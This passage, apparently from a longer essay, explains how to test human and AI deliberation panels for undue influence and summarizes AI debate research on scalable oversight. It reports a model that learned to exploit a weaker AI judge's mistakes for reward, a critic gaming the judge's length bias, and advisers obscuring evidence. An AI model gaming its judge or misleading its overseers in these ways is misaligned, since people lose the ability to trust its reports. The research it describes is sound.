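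A designer can measure one participant's influence by replacing him with various other people and comparing the results. Suppose a panel approves the vaccine trial in 68 percent of runs with the radio host and in 50 percent with his replacements, a difference of 18 points. To find out why, the designer gives the replacements a plain list of every fact and reason he used. If approval rises to 56 percent, about 6 of the 18 points came from what he said, and the other 12 came from something else, such as how he said it or how often. This split is rough, because a clear explanation can be a legitimate part of a good argument. Replacing him is better than removing him, since a smaller panel may behave differently for other reasons.

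*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used a similar design on panels of AI judges. Each question went to two panels that were identical except for one judge's belief about the topic. Reversing that belief turned a majority for the right belief into a majority for the wrong one. In seven-judge panels made up of one model, outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up 17 percent of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 9 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11 and 28 percent. Three-judge panels showed the same reversal less clearly. This is some of the best evidence that mixing helps the right answer prevail, though only for mixtures of models.

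A designer can test for undue influence by swapping participants' names and speaking order. For example, the designer puts Ana's name on Ben's messages and Ben's on Ana's, without changing the text. Any effect on the verdict is undue influence if the question is about values. On a factual question, a name may be real evidence, so the designer should swap people with equal expertise or keep the note on how each person learned their facts.

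Speaking order can strongly affect which side a judge favors. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), pairs of AI models argued about moral dilemmas and other disputed questions in front of an AI judge. When the models took turns, the judge favored whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and always had the last word. A tree can avoid this advantage by having people write at the same time, but the parent still reads the answers in some order, so the designer should test both orders.

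A designer can test whether a tree is biased toward yes by running it with two opposite wordings of the same question. In some runs, the question is whether the city should allow payment, and in others, whether it should forbid it. If 62 percent of runs with the first wording end in yes, 38 percent with the second should too. If 46 percent do instead, the tree is biased toward yes. Support for payment is then 62 percent by one wording and 54 percent by the other, and the designer should report both figures. The test is weaker when the wordings aren't exact opposites, because people may reasonably see them as different questions.

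### Giving the persuasive participant the wrong side

A replacement test shows how much influence the host has, but not whether it helps. For that, the designer needs questions with known answers and has the host argue for the right answer in half the runs and the wrong one in the other half. Let *a* be the share of runs in which readers accept his answer when it is right, and *b* the share when it is wrong. The readers' accuracy is the average of *a* and 1 − *b*, which can be written as

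½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

| Who argues | Accepted when right (*a*) | Accepted when wrong (*b*) | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary participant | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| The host | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| The host, with someone checking his claims | 90% | 30% | 80% |

The host wins far more often than an ordinary participant, but his readers are no more accurate. Persuasive skill helps readers reach the truth only if it raises *a* more than *b*.

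In real deliberations the host chooses his own side, and he may be right much more than half the time. The test therefore measures how well readers are protected when he is wrong, but not how often he is wrong.

Having a host knowingly defend a wrong answer may also make him look less dangerous than he is, because he may argue less convincingly than a host who sincerely believes it. Carro and colleagues found that AI models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. A designer can correct for this by giving one copy of the host misleading evidence, letting him reach the wrong conclusion himself, and then putting him on the panel.

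Rating the quality of his arguments can't replace the test. In the same experiment, another AI model compared each debater's arguments for and against the debater's own beliefs. It rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant, although they were less persuasive.

### Does persuasive skill favor truth?

Researchers studying AI debate have run many versions of the wrong-side test. In AI debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers hope debate will help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, because lying convincingly should be harder than refuting a lie. They often compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge hears no opponent.

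Persuasion by a lone adviser does not seem to favor truth much. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments in which the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with this adviser than in debates, and many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their final judgments had a correlation of 0.41 with the truth after debates and 0.20 after hearing from a lone adviser. A lone adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

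*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy fell slightly after a session with a lone adviser, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. When people voted after the debate, accuracy rose more, from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Discussing the debate with others did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

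Weaker AI models made less reliable judges. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true or false belief before each debate, its overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 52.3 to 50.8 percent. But accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent when the model started with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when it started with the false one. Debate reinforced whatever the judge already believed, and the two changes partly cancelled out in the average. A lone adviser had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 percent for judges that started with the true belief and raising it from 11 to 21 percent for the others. A designer should therefore report results separately for panels that started right and panels that started wrong.

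Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge. One model solved programming or logic problems and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judgments in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge summarized the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for questions that are harder to verify.

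Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. A single critique was enough, and further rounds of rebuttal neither helped nor hurt at the time of judging.

Training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on math problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. When they also trained a critic to argue against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent when the model trained on the correct answers.

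The critic could also exploit the judge, which was biased toward length. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but left less room for careful explanations. In a deliberation tree, the same limit would restrain the host but also cut the nurse's caveats.

Persuasive skill tends to favor truth when a capable opponent can expose mistakes and the judge checks the arguments, and there is little reason to expect it to do so otherwise. An earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) fits this. The debaters had read a text that the weaker judges had not, and making both debaters more persuasive helped the judges.

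This is awkward for the simplest mixed tree, which has one person at each node. The parent hears only one answer to each subquestion, so every participant is a lone adviser. Evidence from Elasky and colleagues suggests that adding one short critique of each answer by a different participant would help, provided the critic knows more than the parent and the parent checks the critique. This would roughly double the size of the tree if the critics asked no subquestions of their own.

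### Planting a hidden profile

A designer can test whether a tree loses private knowledge by giving some participants facts that the others don't have. Invented facts work best, because no participant can already know the answer. The designer runs the same question in three versions.

1. Every panelist gets all the facts.
2. The facts that point to the right answer are scattered, one or two per panelist, and everyone shares the misleading ones.
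3. The misleading facts are scattered, and everyone shares the useful ones.

Suppose the panel is right in 80 percent of runs in the first version and 45 percent in the second. Scattering the useful facts has lowered its accuracy by 35 percentage points. If the panel were right in only 50 percent of runs in the first version, even with all the facts, the main problem would be its reasoning, and a better procedure for sharing facts would not help much. The third version detects panels that have merely learned to trust whatever only one person knows.

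The designer can then change who holds the key fact. If the panel is right in 70 percent of runs when the host has it and 40 percent when the former trial volunteer has it, the panel is giving more weight to who is speaking than to the fact. In a larger tree, the designer plants the fact at the bottom and searches for it in the written answers at each level. If it usually disappears at the third level, the instructions for summarizing at that level need work.

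### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a tree approves the trial in 50 percent of runs without the host, and the designer wants to detect a rise to 60 percent. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two approval rates. For a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, each arm of the test needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

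runs. Here that is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25)/0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so it takes about 390 runs per arm. A rise to 70 percent would need only about 90 runs per arm, but a rise to 55 percent would need about 1,560.

Running a ten-level tree 780 times would take about 870 billion nodes, which is too many for anyone to run. But a panel of five with an outside reader takes six copies, so 780 runs of one panel take 4,680 copies. The designer can save the lower nodes' answers once and rerun only the top, but the result then applies only to those saved answers.

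The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. This is reasonable when all the runs use one question, but the results then apply only to that question. A designer could instead run each of 39 questions ten times, with different questions in the two arms. If runs of the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 390 runs are equivalent to only 390/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 105, independent runs. Using the same questions in both arms helps, because differences in difficulty then cancel.

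Testing many people also produces false alarms. If a designer tests twenty harmless participants, each with a 5 percent chance of being wrongly flagged as unduly influential, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will be flagged. The designer should retest anyone flagged, using new runs, before limiting their role.

### What the tests cannot settle

The test that gives the host the wrong side can't be used on "Is it acceptable to pay people for this risk?", because the question has no known answer. The other tests still apply, but only some of their results are easy to interpret. If the verdict changes when the designer swaps names or reverses the speaking order, something other than reasons is affecting it. But a change when Ben replaces Ana may only mean that Ben has different values, which a mixed tree is supposed to take into account.

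A designer might test the host on factual questions and assume he has the same kind of influence on moral ones. That assumption is a reasonable precaution if he misleads people in the test, but a good result is less reassuring because readers have fewer ways to check him on questions of value.

In Carro and colleagues' debates, the AI judge usually sided with the same position on a given question, whoever argued for it. When both sides wrote at the same time, it did so 84.5 percent of the time on average. This result doesn't show whether the judge recognized the better position or had an opinion from the start that no argument could change. A designer could tell which by using questions with known answers.

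Suppose, finally, that Ana takes part in two trees with different but equally fair briefings. She ends at 0.4 in one and 0.9 in the other, and neither result depends on names, order or wording. No further test can show which is closer to the view she would hold after full consideration. The designer can give her both sets of reasons, but her answer will also be an opinion formed after reading persuasive arguments.
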